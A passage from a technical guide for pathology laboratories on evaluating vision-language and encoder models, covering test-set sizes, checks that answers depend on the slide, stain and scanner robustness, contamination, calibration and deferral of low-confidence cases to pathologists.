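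**With 500 slides**, there is enough data to train a small classifier, and 200 test slides narrow the interval to about 5 points either side. Two or three encoders are worth comparing on the tuning slides. Ammeling and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which encoders differed more when only 75 to 300 patients were available for training.

The laboratory should also train once on half of the 240 slides. If accuracy rises clearly from 120 to 240 slides, more labels will probably help. If it hardly changes, the encoder may be limiting accuracy, and low-rank adapters are the next thing to try.

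**With 5,000 slides**, the interval shrinks to about 2 points either side, and adapting the encoder becomes realistic. However, most of the evidence for LoRA here comes from single cells or small images with their own labels, rather than from slide-level labels. A laboratory with only slide labels needs a method like Kumar and Vanderbilt's. It should adopt the adapted encoder only if it beats the frozen one on the tuning slides. Updating all the weights of a large model makes sense only if pathologists have also marked regions on many slides.

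All three plans have too few test slides of rare types. If the model finds all four type D slides in the 200-slide test, its true miss rate for that type could still be 53%. If it finds 30 out of 30, the rate could still be nearly 10%. To support a miss rate below 5%, the laboratory needs 59 type D slides in the test. In the largest plan, it can move 29 from the training and tuning groups to the test, leaving 41 for those groups. It should then report results for each type separately and restore type D's weight to 2% when calculating overall accuracy.

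With 500 slides, only ten are of type D, which is too few for both training and testing. Copying them does not help. In a study of childhood cancers by He and colleagues, the best score rose from 44.2% with one slide per subtype to 54.3% with five, but only to 55.1% with ten, because some subtypes had no more than five different slides and the rest of their ten were repeats.

Borrowing type D slides from another hospital adds information, but the laboratory should borrow slides of the other three types from there too. Otherwise the classifier can learn to treat that hospital's stain as a sign of type D. If the laboratory can't get enough type D slides, it should leave that type out of the model's intended use and have a pathologist check every slide for it.

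## Checking that answers depend on the slide and hold across wording and hospitals

A model can score well on a test for the wrong reason, however much a laboratory has adapted it. A chat model's answers may depend on the wording of the question instead of the slide, and an image encoder's output may depend on a hospital's stain instead of the tissue. The laboratory can check for these problems by changing one factor at a time and repeating the test.

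| Check | What should happen | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove the slide | Accuracy falls to about what guessing would score | Accuracy hardly changes |
| 2. Swap in a slide from another patient with a different diagnosis | The answer changes to fit the new slide | The model repeats its first answer |
| 3. Reorder the answer options | The model picks the same option in its new position | Accuracy falls |
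| 4. Replace the right option with "none of the above" | The model picks "none of the above" | It picks one of the wrong options |
| 5. Reword the question without changing its meaning | The answer stays the same | Answers change, even if accuracy doesn't |
| 6. Change the scanner or hospital | The same tissue gets the same answer, and accuracy holds on the new hospital's cases | Answers change with the scan, or accuracy falls |

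All six checks suit a chat model that answers multiple-choice questions. A contrastive model can't answer without an image, so the last two checks matter most for it. A trained classifier that takes no text needs only the last check.

### SlideChat scored the same without the slide

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran the first four checks on two pathology-trained chat models, SlideChat and WSI-LLaVA. They used 1,227 multiple-choice questions from SlideBench about slides in the TCGA archive.

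| Model | Slide provided | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SlideChat | Yes | 74.82% |
| SlideChat | No | 74.41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the language model on which SlideChat is built | No | 43.52% |
| Always choosing the most common letter | No | 40.7% |

SlideChat answered only five more of 1,227 questions correctly with the slide than without it, a difference well within chance. Its accuracy also didn't change measurably when it was given another patient's slide, even on questions about grade and stage. The swap is the more informative test because a model that relies on the slide should be misled by the wrong one, whereas a model with no slide might fall back on general knowledge it wouldn't otherwise use. WSI-LLaVA did lose accuracy in both tests, but only a few points.

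Qwen2.5-7B scored barely higher than a strategy of always choosing the most common letter, so general medical knowledge can't explain SlideChat's score. Zhang and colleagues attribute the other 31 points to patterns in SlideChat's training questions and answers. Suppose "moderately differentiated" is the right answer to 60% of the training questions about breast tumour grade. A model that always gives this answer will score 60% on a test with the same mix. If other kinds of question also have their own usual answers, the model can reach a high overall score without a slide. It would be wrong about every patient whose tumour is unusual, and the question often matters most for those patients.

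Reordering the options lowered the accuracy of both models. When "none of the above" replaced the correct option, SlideChat scored below the 40.7% it would have got by always choosing the most common letter. It usually chose a wrong diagnosis instead of "none of the above", which is a serious fault in a laboratory where the list of options may be incomplete.

These results also weaken one argument for specialised training, because part of SlideChat's lead over GPT-5 on SlideBench may come from having learned the usual answers. The checks covered only two slide-level models and one multiple-choice benchmark, so a laboratory that wants free-text answers has to repeat them in that format.

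### Other models answer many questions without an image

In *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?*, a separate group (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with and without images on five public pathology benchmarks in July 2026. Random guessing would have scored 32.2% on average.

| Model | Without images | With images | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.5% | 76.0% | 22.5 |
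| GPT-5.4 | 46.9% | 68.1% | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 38.0% | 56.3% | 18.3 |
| PathGen-LLaVA, pathology-trained | 48.0% | 57.8% | 9.8 |
| Patho-R1, pathology-trained | 43.8% | 55.4% | 11.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the base of Patho-R1 | 34.4% | 47.0% | 12.6 |

PathGen-LLaVA and Qwen3-VL 32B are almost equally accurate with images, but the images add nearly twice as much to Qwen3-VL's score. Training in pathology raised Patho-R1's accuracy by 8.4 points with images and by 9.4 without them, so most of its gain on these tests could come from better guessing.

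The gain is only a rough measure of how much a model uses the image, because a model that could answer from the text alone may still use the image when it has one. Swapping in a different image helps show whether it does. On a small set from the PathMMU benchmark, PathGen-LLaVA scored 62.6% with the right image and 57.4% with a different image from the same part of the benchmark. Patho-R1 fell further, from 63.1% to 44.6%, so its answers depended more on the image.

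The PathBind team then tried to remove the guessable questions. It started with 13,139 questions, discarded invalid ones, duplicates and those that several language models could answer from the text alone, and had pathologists choose 1,500 of the rest. It added 600 new questions about images from a private teaching atlas. Gemini 3 Pro still averaged 54.2% on this set without images, where random guessing would score 25%. Filtering evidently can't remove all the clues, so a chat model's accuracy means little without its text-only score.

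The atlas also provided the best evidence that general-purpose models use images. On its diagnostic reasoning questions, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 36.7% without the image to 79.2% with it, and GPT-5.4's rose from 30.8% to 70.0%. The text of these questions revealed little about the answers. The questions are also closer to what a laboratory needs than most public ones, although teaching images tend to be unusually clear.

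Some software displays a heat map of the areas a model gives weight to. Users may take this as proof that the model used the right area, but it can't replace the swap test. PathBind examined internal attention in the ten models where it was accessible, and found that it was spread widely over the image and changed little when the question named a different structure. On the larger of two sets of marked regions, the overlap between the best model's attention and the region the question was about was 23.3% of their combined area. Attention is an imperfect guide to what determines an answer, so these figures don't prove that the models didn't use the relevant tissue.

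### Rewording the question

Zhang and colleagues also rephrased SlideBench questions without changing their meaning. They tested SlideChat, two general-purpose chat models (Qwen3-VL and InternVL3) and a language model that received no image. Accuracy did not change measurably for any of the four, but 8% to 23% of the answers changed. When the researchers also changed the sentence that introduces the question, the share rose to 25%.

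Rewording questions can change a model's answers without changing its accuracy. If a model gets 75 of 100 questions right, and rewording turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, it still scores 75. But for those 20 patients, two pathologists who asked the same question about the same slide in different words could receive different diagnoses, and neither would know that the other wording gave another answer.

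A laboratory can measure how often rewording a question changes the answer, even on slides that nobody has labelled. When a question has only one right answer, two different answers can't both be right. So if a share f of the answers changes between two wordings, the average error rate over the two is at least f/2. A model that changes 23% of its answers must be wrong at least 11.5% of the time on average, and could be wrong far more often. The laboratory should first ask each question twice in identical words, because some chat models vary their answers even then.

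Keeping the wording constant in the software makes the results repeatable, but it doesn't make the unstable answers correct. When the two wordings give different answers to a question, at most one of those answers can be correct.

Contrastive models have the same weakness, as Cheng and colleagues found when they reworded diagnoses.

### Changes that alter the meaning

A model that ignored the text would still be stable across wordings, so a contrastive model also has to distinguish "invasion" from "no invasion", although the two phrases share a word and often appear in similar captions.

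In *PathoHR*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could distinguish original captions from altered ones, using images and captions from pathology textbooks. They deleted important phrases, replaced single words or changed the order of phrases, then measured how often each model matched the image to the original caption rather than the altered one. With single words replaced, CONCH chose the original 47% to 53% of the time and the general-purpose CLIP 47% to 52%, depending on the kind of word. The best existing model, MI-Zero, scored 55% to 61%. With phrases reordered, CONCH scored 36% to 44% and PLIP about 30%. Huang and colleagues describe many of these results as no better than chance.

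Not every failure in this test would be a medical error, because a language model chose the replacement words and some may have been harmless, and moving a phrase often leaves a caption's meaning intact. The researchers had also trained every existing model except CLIP on other captions from the same collection, so the scores don't describe the models as released. Even so, a laboratory shouldn't assume that a contrastive model can handle a prompt whose meaning depends on a single word. The laboratory can test this by writing its own pairs, such as "tumour at the margin" and "tumour clear of the margin", and checking them on slides where the correct description is known.

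Giving a chat model a false clinical history is a useful test of the reports it writes. In *PathGLS*, Chen, Meng and Su (2026) had three chat models write a report, then again after a change in stain colour and again with a misleading history in the prompt. Their stability score is 1 if the meaning of the report never changes. The 4-billion-parameter MedGemma scored 0.75 on patches from PathMMU but only 0.32 on whole slides from TCGA. Quilt-LLaVA scored 0.72 and 0.73. The score averages the effects of colour and history, so a reader can't tell from it which one changed the report. A model that repeats the same mistake also scores well. A laboratory should run the two tests separately and have a pathologist judge whether the diagnosis changed.

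### Test material in the training data

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test material or something close to it. Zhang and colleagues consider three of the most widely used pathology benchmarks, PathMMU, PathVQA and Quilt-VQA, to be at risk. The benchmarks' images come from journal articles, textbooks, teaching videos and social media, and many pathology training sets, including those of PLIP and QuiltNet, draw on the same sources. *PathoHR* may have the same problem because its test captions come from textbooks.

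Whole-slide tests and the training of several models both rely heavily on TCGA. Even when the test slides differ from the training slides, they may share the same hospitals, report style and usual answers, as SlideChat's result illustrates. People outside the developer often cannot check for overlap. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* tested PLIP and QuiltNet on public colorectal patches and states that it is not known whether either model saw those images in training.

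Removing the image can reveal that a model has memorised questions, but not that it has memorised images, because it no longer receives them. The best protection is to test the model on a set of the laboratory's own slides that have never been online, preferably from patients diagnosed after the model's release. If accuracy on these is much lower than on public slides of the same diseases, possible reasons include contamination and the change of hospital.

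### How hospital and scanner affect the encoder

Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways. For example, *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) notes that in the CAMELYON collection of lymph nodes, patches from Utrecht are markedly more purple than those from Nijmegen. These differences have no medical meaning, but they change the vector that an encoder produces. Any system built on the encoder is therefore affected too, as *HERO* (2026) notes about diagnostic models in general.

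The PathoROB benchmark, published in June 2026, measures how differences between hospitals affect pathology encoders. The Berlin research institute BIFOLD, which developed it with the pathology company Aignostics and other partners, reports testing 20 encoders on about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres. A simple classifier could identify the hospital from the encoders' vectors with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a model labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had learned to associate that hospital with healthy tissue.

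PathoROB's main score, the robustness index, looks at which patches an encoder places close together. For each patch, it counts two kinds of near neighbour: those of the same tissue class from another hospital (SO), and those of another class from the same hospital (OS). *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) gives the formula:

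robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

If 60 neighbours match in class and 40 match in hospital, the index is 0.6. A score of 1 would mean that tissue class always outweighs hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports scores from 0.463 to 0.877 for the 20 encoders, and those trained on more data tended to do better. BIFOLD lists models trained on both images and text among the best, which is a good sign for the encoders in vision-language models. Encoder size helps only up to a point. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) tested twelve encoders against eleven realistic image changes, and mid-sized ones held up as well as larger ones or better.

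An encoder can contain information about the hospital without harming the diagnosis, so the errors matter more than the index. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong et al., 2025) examined the errors of ten encoders and traced mistakes about cancer type to images of other cancers from the same hospital. TCGA makes this shortcut especially easy to learn because each of its source codes stands for one hospital and one type of cancer, so a classifier that recognises the source has also found the diagnosis.

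Zero-shot models don't learn this shortcut from a laboratory's labels, but a change in stain or scanner still shifts their image vectors and not their prompt vectors. Because an image's similarity scores for two diagnoses are often close, a small shift can change many answers.

Standardising colours and correcting the vectors for each hospital reduce the problem, but *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that using both did not remove the drop in accuracy between hospitals. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, propose a correction that uses other regions of the same slide to estimate the scanner's effect. Across two encoders and five scanners, it brought the vectors of the same tissue 16% to 39% closer together. They measured the distance between vectors and did not test whether the correction improves diagnosis.

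### Whether further training helps

The answer depends on what the encoders are trained to do. Two groups have trained existing encoders to reduce the effect of scanners and stains. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) raised the average robustness index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87. The table shows five of the ten.

| Encoder | CAMELYON, before | CAMELYON, after | Average of three collections, before | Average, after |
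|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.799 | 0.935 | 0.858 | 0.918 |
| UNI2-h | 0.544 | 0.901 | 0.757 | 0.908 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.382 | 0.872 | 0.622 | 0.885 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 | 0.702 | 0.469 | 0.806 |
| Phikon | 0.011 | 0.244 | 0.476 | 0.630 |

Before this training, Phikon-v2's vectors for the CAMELYON patches were grouped by hospital, regardless of whether the patch contained a metastasis. Three hospitals with the same model of scanner formed a single group. Afterwards, the vectors were grouped largely by whether the patch contained a metastasis and no longer by hospital, although none of the five hospitals had supplied training data. Filiot and colleagues, who work for the company Waiv, do not explain the method in their paper, so others can't yet apply it to their own encoders.

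The second group published its method, SPECTRA, in November 2026. It uses images of the same tissue stained with 13 versions of hematoxylin and eosin and scanned on seven scanners. Training requires no diagnoses. It adjusts low-rank adapters so that the same spot gets similar vectors across stains and scanners, while different spots get dissimilar ones. The PathoROB index rose for all seven encoders, to about 0.9 for most. But the group also used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, so these gains are probably somewhat inflated, as a laboratory's results would be if it chose prompts using its test slides.

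Improving the index did little to improve diagnosis on the same patches. When the SPECTRA researchers classified PathoROB's patches by their nearest neighbours, balanced accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point on average. The benchmark balances tissue classes across hospitals, so recognising the hospital helps little. A better index should help more where hospital and diagnosis are linked, as they usually are in real training data. The encoders did improve on average in separate slide-classification tests.

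Fine-tuning on the task can have the opposite effect, because training on one hospital's labels favours any feature that predicts the diagnosis there, including the stain. The evidence is thin and mixed. A review, *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), cites a comparison by Enda and colleagues in which a fully fine-tuned UNI and a classifier on a frozen UNI performed similarly on local cases, but the frozen version did better on cases from an outside collection. In the study of dividing cells, however, low-rank adapters did far better than linear probes on unfamiliar tumour types, perhaps partly because only the adapters were trained on images with varied colours. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) also combined adapters with strong image variation in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, and found fewer traces of the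 source collection in the encoder's output.

A laboratory that fine-tunes should therefore use slides from several hospitals and scanners if it can, vary the colours during training, and compare the fine-tuned model with a classifier trained on the frozen encoder's outputs.

### Testing adapted and unadapted systems alike

Both kinds of system should undergo the same two tests. In the first, the laboratory scans the same glass slides on a second scanner and counts the answers that change. The tissue is identical, so any change beyond what repeated runs on one scan produce must come from the scan. If the answer changes for none of 59 slides from different patients, the laboratory can be 95% confident that it would change for fewer than 5% of such slides. The laboratory should also compare the scores behind the answers. The SPECTRA paper cites a controlled study in which the area under the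 ROC curve stayed largely stable across scanners while the models' calibration shifted. With a cut-off of 0.50, a cancer that scores 0.52 on one scanner and 0.47 on another goes from flagged to missed, even if the ranking of the slides is unchanged. Robustness training doesn't necessarily solve this, since SPECTRA made calibration worse for several encoders.

The second test uses new cases from a hospital that supplied no training or tuning slides. The laboratory should choose between the systems by their accuracy there, not by how much each one drops. Suppose a fine-tuned system falls from 94% to 86% at the new hospital, while an unadapted one falls from 80% to 79%. The fine-tuned system drops more but still makes a third fewer errors there. The laboratory should then check whether those errors favour the diagnosis most common in training slides with a similar stain, which would suggest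 that the system has learned to recognise a hospital by its stain.

A new scanner, a new batch of stain or an updated model can each change the answers, so the laboratory should keep the glass slides from the first test and repeat the tests on them after every such change.

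## Deciding when the model should hand a case to a pathologist

A system that is too inaccurate to answer every case may still be useful on the cases where it is confident, if pathologists read the rest. This approach, called deferral, works only if the model's confidence tends to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. The laboratory must set the confidence cut-off using different cases from those it uses to test the system. It must then count the cases below the cut-off, because pathologists will still have to read them.

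### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A program sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

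Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The example below uses 100 invented slides.

| Stated confidence | Slides | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 36 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 20 points |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.10.

The accuracy-coverage curve shows how accurate the model would be at each level of coverage, the share of cases it answers, if it deferred the cases it was least confident about. In the example, the model is right on 72% of slides if it answers all 100, 80% if it answers the 80 it is most confident about, and 90% if it answers the top 40. A laboratory that needs 90% accuracy from the model would send the other 60 slides to a pathologist. The area under the curve is the average accuracy over all levels of coverage. If the model's confidence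 were unrelated to whether it was right, the curve would be flat at 72%.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee a useful curve. A model with 72% confidence on every slide would have an ECE of zero, but no cut-off could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A model with confidences of 99%, 98% and 97% for the three groups would have an ECE of 0.26 and the same curve as in the example. For deferral, the order of the confidence values matters more than the values. One measure of that order is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.74 in the example, and 0.5 would mean that confidence carries no information.

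Even a perfect ranking of cases by confidence can't make up for low accuracy. If a model is right on a share a of all cases, and the laboratory requires accuracy t on the cases it answers, the model can answer at most a/t of all cases. With a required accuracy of 95%, a model that is right on 40% of all cases could answer at most 42% of them, so pathologists would read at least 58%. If the model were right on 90%, pathologists would read at least 5%.

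### Asking for probabilities can change the answer

The simplest way to get a confidence value from a chat model is to ask for one. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (November 2026) shows that the way of asking can also affect the diagnosis. The researchers had the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma sort colorectal patches into nine tissue types, using 10,004 patches from one collection and 7,180 from another with different patients. In one prompt they asked for the three most likely types with their probabilities, and in another they asked for a probability for each of the nine.

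| Prompt | Accuracy, first collection | Accuracy, second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Three most likely types | 38.2% | 42.2% |
| All nine types, with no reasoning or chosen answer allowed | 22.2% | 27.2% |

On the patches where both prompts produced a usable answer, asking for all nine probabilities lowered accuracy by 14.8 points in the first collection and 13.4 in the second.

The cause was an instruction at the end of the nine-type prompt, not the number of probabilities. It told the model not to add commentary, reasoning or a chosen answer. People often include such an instruction so that software can read the output. When the researchers removed it and repeated the test on 1,800 patches from each collection, with enough room for the model to reason, accuracy rose by about 19 points, to roughly the level of the three-type prompt. With the instruction in place, the model had given about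 four-fifths of its answers as a single tissue type. It had also assigned all nine types a probability of zero on about 7% of patches, mostly fat and empty background.

The researchers removed the bans on reasoning and on choosing an answer at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show which ban caused the drop. The size of the drop may also be specific to MedGemma, since three other chat models lost only 2 to 5 points with the nine-type prompt. A laboratory that uses such an instruction should test the model with and without it.

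Even with the better prompt, MedGemma was wrong on about six patches in ten.

### Which signals ranked MedGemma's errors

The researchers compared three confidence signals. The table gives the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Signal | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated in a single query | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Spread of the probabilities given for the top three types | 0.59 | 0.68 |
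| Spread of the first-token probabilities | 0.72 | 0.71 |

MedGemma's stated confidence was useless for deciding which cases to hand to a pathologist. In a companion study, *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, the model gave 95% confidence for 96% of patches. The 0.53 in the table also comes from that study.

The best signal came from the probabilities that a chat model computes as it writes. For each token, a word or part of a word, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The researchers took the five most probable candidates for the first token of the answer and calculated their entropy:

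H = −Σ p × log p

Entropy is low when one candidate dominates and high when several are about equally likely. Compared with deferring patches at random, deferring those with the highest entropy raised average accuracy over all levels of coverage by 18 points in both collections, about half the gain possible with a perfect order. Deferring by the spread of the top three probabilities raised it by 5 points in one collection and 13 in the other, so a cut-off based on that spread might behave differently at another hospital.

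However, token probabilities don't always show which answers to defer. The companion study used a prompt that asked for one label and measured the probability of that label. In the second collection, deferring by this measure did worse than deferring at random. MedGemma gave "smooth muscle" an average probability of 94% but was right on only 13% of those answers. It gave fat and background lower probabilities, 80% to 84%, but was right on 88% of those answers. Deferring the lowest-probability answers would therefore have removed many of the right ones first. The second collection comes from only 25 slides, so this failure may not recur elsewhere, but a laboratory should still check the measure with the exact prompt it will use. Some commercial services don't provide token probabilities.

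Changing the prompt did not fix MedGemma's stated confidence. Instructing the model to lower its confidence on ambiguous images left its average confidence at 95%. A reorganised prompt with step-by-step instructions produced confidence values that ranked errors somewhat better than chance (0.61 and 0.65), but accuracy fell to about 27%.

Because rewording a question can change a model's answer, agreement between prompts can also help decide which cases to hand to a pathologist. MedGemma gave the same answer to five different prompts on 11% of the first collection's patches, and 78% of those answers were right. In the second collection, the figures were 12% and 76%. This method needs five queries per patch and would leave almost nine patches in ten to a pathologist.

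### Contrastive models can be underconfident

Contrastive models can instead be underconfident. In the Histo-VL benchmark, Al Majzoub and colleagues found high ECE for all seven models, generally highest for identifying tissue types. With averaged captions, CONCH got 76% of colorectal patches right but had an ECE of 0.61, up from 0.53 with a single caption. Its confidence was far too low. If confidence was too low in every bin, it averaged about 15%, barely above the 11% that assigning equal probability to all nine tissue types would give. Multiplying the similarities by too small a scale factor would produce this pattern.

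Underconfidence misleads anyone who reads the percentage as the chance of being right, but the percentages can still help decide which cases to hand to a pathologist. A laboratory can use labelled cases to rescale them without changing any diagnosis. It should then check the accuracy-coverage curve as well as the ECE, because rescaling can lower the ECE without making the percentages better at separating right diagnoses from wrong ones. In the companion study, rescaling MedGemma's stated confidence cut its ECE from 0.55 to 0.11, but only because almost every value moved to about 50%, closer to the model's accuracy of 41%.

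Contrastive models also differ in how well their confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. On the same colorectal patches, the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one was 0.59 for zero-shot PLIP and 0.67 to 0.68 for QuiltNet.

Published evaluations contain little of this information. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 51 pathology vision-language systems and found no reports of calibrated confidence for any of them. They also found that developers were not using selective prediction, in which a model answers only the cases where its confidence is high. A laboratory will usually have to measure both itself.

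### Confident explanations for wrong answers

*Illusion of competence* (Kukuljan, Dasdelen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detailed explanations give pathologists another way to spot errors in cytology, the study of individual cells. It used four general-purpose chat models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-VL2) and three biomedical models (LLaVA-Med, CONCH and BiomedCLIP). Gemini had the highest weighted F1 score in every row of the table.

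| Dataset and task | Random guessing | Best zero-shot | Best with one example per class | Published specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCervix, 29 classes of cervical cells | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| BMC, 21 types of bone marrow cell | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Acevedo, 11 types of blood cell | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| WBCAtt, 11 features of white blood cells | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.91 |

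The figures in the last column come from the datasets' original publications. Some of these used accuracy or another form of F1, so the column shows only roughly how far the chat models fell behind. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 are also well behind the models on sale in December 2026, and CONCH learned mainly from images of tissue rather than of single cells.

On the blood cells, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama mostly answered "lymphocyte" or "segmented neutrophil", which together make up more than 75% of white cells in normal blood. CONCH mostly chose segmented neutrophils or myelocytes. Because the test had about 50 images of each cell type, favoring these few types produced low scores. On ordinary blood samples, it would give much higher overall accuracy, but the models would still miss the rare abnormal cells that matter most.

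The models' confidence was not a useful way to identify these errors. The researchers asked each model how certain it was and converted its reply to a five-point scale. The correlation between confidence and being right was 0.03 for GPT-4o, 0.05 for Gemini and 0.002 for Llama, where zero means no relationship. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 200 blood images per type raised its correlation to 0.20 but also made it more confident overall.

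An expert then rated the fine-tuned model's explanations for 55 right answers and 55 wrong ones. Almost all the explanations for right answers were excellent. The expert rated 30% of the explanations for wrong answers as poor or misleading, so the other 70% were at least fair. The model often described the textbook features of the cell type it had named instead of the cell in the image. In one case, it described an unsegmented, kidney-shaped nucleus as segmented. A pathologist who judged answers by the quality of their explanations would miss many errors.

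Fine-tuning GPT-4o was also a poor use of the labels. With 100 images per type, it reached an F1 of 0.74, while a small classifier on DinoBloom, an image encoder trained on blood cells, reached 0.87.

Models are also overconfident on other kinds of medical image. Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis (2026), in *Confident but Unreliable*, tested chat models on brain MRI and found that 33% to 46% of the models' answers were wrong but given with high confidence. Medical training improved tumour detection but did not make the stated confidence more reliable.

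### Deferral in classifiers trained on the task

Deferral has worked better with classifiers trained for one task. Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, trained a network on 941 slides to distinguish adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma of the lung. They ran each patch through the network 30 times, switching off a random part of it each time, and measured uncertainty by how much the 30 answers varied.

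They chose the cut-off using only the training collection, then applied it unchanged to slides from 416 patients in another collection. Accuracy there was 85.3% without deferral and 97.5% on the cases above the cut-off. On slides from the Mayo Clinic, accuracy rose from 94.1% to 100%. Overall, about a quarter of predictions fell below the cut-off, although the share varied between collections.

The method had two weaknesses that matter in a laboratory. It did not help when one diagnosis was ten times as common as the other in the training data, perhaps because there were too few slides of the rarer type. It also let through many cases for which the classifier had no right answer. The researchers gave it 4,015 tumours that were neither adenocarcinoma nor squamous cell carcinoma and came from outside the lung. The system was confident about 862 of them, or 21%. **Deferral therefore can't replace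 a check that each slide falls within the intended use.**

Dolezal and colleagues point out that in the earlier histopathology studies they reviewed, researchers set the cut-offs by hand after they knew how uncertain the model was on the validation cases. That can make deferral look better than it would be on new cases. *Tailored for Real-World* (2020) describes a system that also left low-confidence specimens unclassified. Its developers chose the cut-offs during development, using data from a single reference laboratory.

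Later work shows why a cut-off needs a safety margin. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) tested nine ways of measuring confidence on five general-purpose chat models, using three sets of questions about medical images. The target was no more than 20% errors among accepted answers. A fixed cut-off of 80% confidence missed that target in 12 of the 28 tests in which it accepted any answers. Cut-offs that only just met the target on labelled questions missed it on new ones in 14 of 36 tests. Of the 20 cut-offs chosen with 95% statistical confidence that the error rate was below 20%, only one missed the target.

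The earlier calculation for missed cancers also applies here. For one cut-off fixed in advance, a laboratory would need 59 accepted cases without an error to support an error rate below 5%. If the model accepts only one case in ten, the laboratory would need about 590 labelled cases, and more if it tries several cut-offs on the same cases.

### Can deferral rescue zero-shot use?

The table compares deferral in zero-shot and trained systems. The first three rows use the first collection of colorectal patches, and the fourth row uses the second collection. Google built MedGemma on Gemma-3, a general-purpose model. ResNet-18 is the small image network trained on these tissue types.

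| System and signal | Accuracy on all cases | Deferred | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B, zero-shot, stated confidence | 40.6% | 15% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-3 27B, zero-shot, stated confidence | 35.5% | 15% | 40.4% |
| MedGemma 27B, zero-shot, agreement between five prompts | 40.0% | 89% | 78.1% |
| ResNet-18, trained on the task | 91.1% | 15% | 96.3% |
| Lung cancer classifier, trained on the task | 85.3% | About 25% | 97.5% |

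Deferring cases to pathologists can't make a zero-shot model useful if it is wrong on most cases. Of 10,000 colorectal patches, the five-prompt method would answer about 1,080, get roughly 240 of those wrong, and leave the other 8,920 for pathologists to label.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues found a similar workload on PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images. The five models answered 39.5% of the questions correctly on average. No cut-off chosen from labelled questions could keep the error rate below 20% with the required statistical confidence. With 2,500 labelled questions, half of them used to retrain the measure of confidence, a cut-off could accept 11.4% of answers. That would leave almost 89% for pathologists, and up to one in five accepted answers could still be wrong. No cut-off met an error limit of 10%. These results pool five models, so the best single model might do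 better. The guarantee covers only new questions about the same images, and new patients could be harder.

The labels needed to set a cut-off may be more useful for training. A linear probe on PLIP's image encoder, trained on about 20,000 labelled patches, classified 94.7% of the second colorectal collection correctly without deferring any patches, compared with 53.8% for zero-shot PLIP.

Deferral is more promising where zero-shot accuracy is already high. KEEP's balanced accuracy on lung cancer subtypes was 94.1%. If its plain accuracy were the same, using a perfect signal to defer only 4% of slides would raise accuracy on the rest to 98%. Real signals require more deferrals. The trained lung classifier deferred about a quarter of cases, twice the 12.5% that a perfect signal would have required for the same gain. For a contrastive model, a laboratory could use the gap between the two highest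 similarities as the signal and measure, on its own slides, how well that gap separates wrong answers from right ones.

The laboratory should also report the model's accuracy and deferral rate for each diagnosis. On colorectal tissue, some of MedGemma's most reliable answers were for fat and empty background, which pathologists recognise at a glance. If the 30% of slides a model answers are the easy ones, it may save much less than 30% of the pathologist's reading time.

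## Running a silent trial and meeting the rules for clinical use

A system that does well on stored slides can still fail in daily work, where scans arrive late or out of focus, the mix of patients changes, and the software may pick up the wrong slide. In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases but its output stays hidden from the people treating the patient, so the laboratory can check for these problems without putting patients at risk. EAGLE, a fine-tuned model for lung cancer, shows what such a trial can add. The law then determines whether a laboratory may use the system in patient care, and it treats a product on sale differently from a test that the laboratory develops itself.

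### EAGLE's task and training

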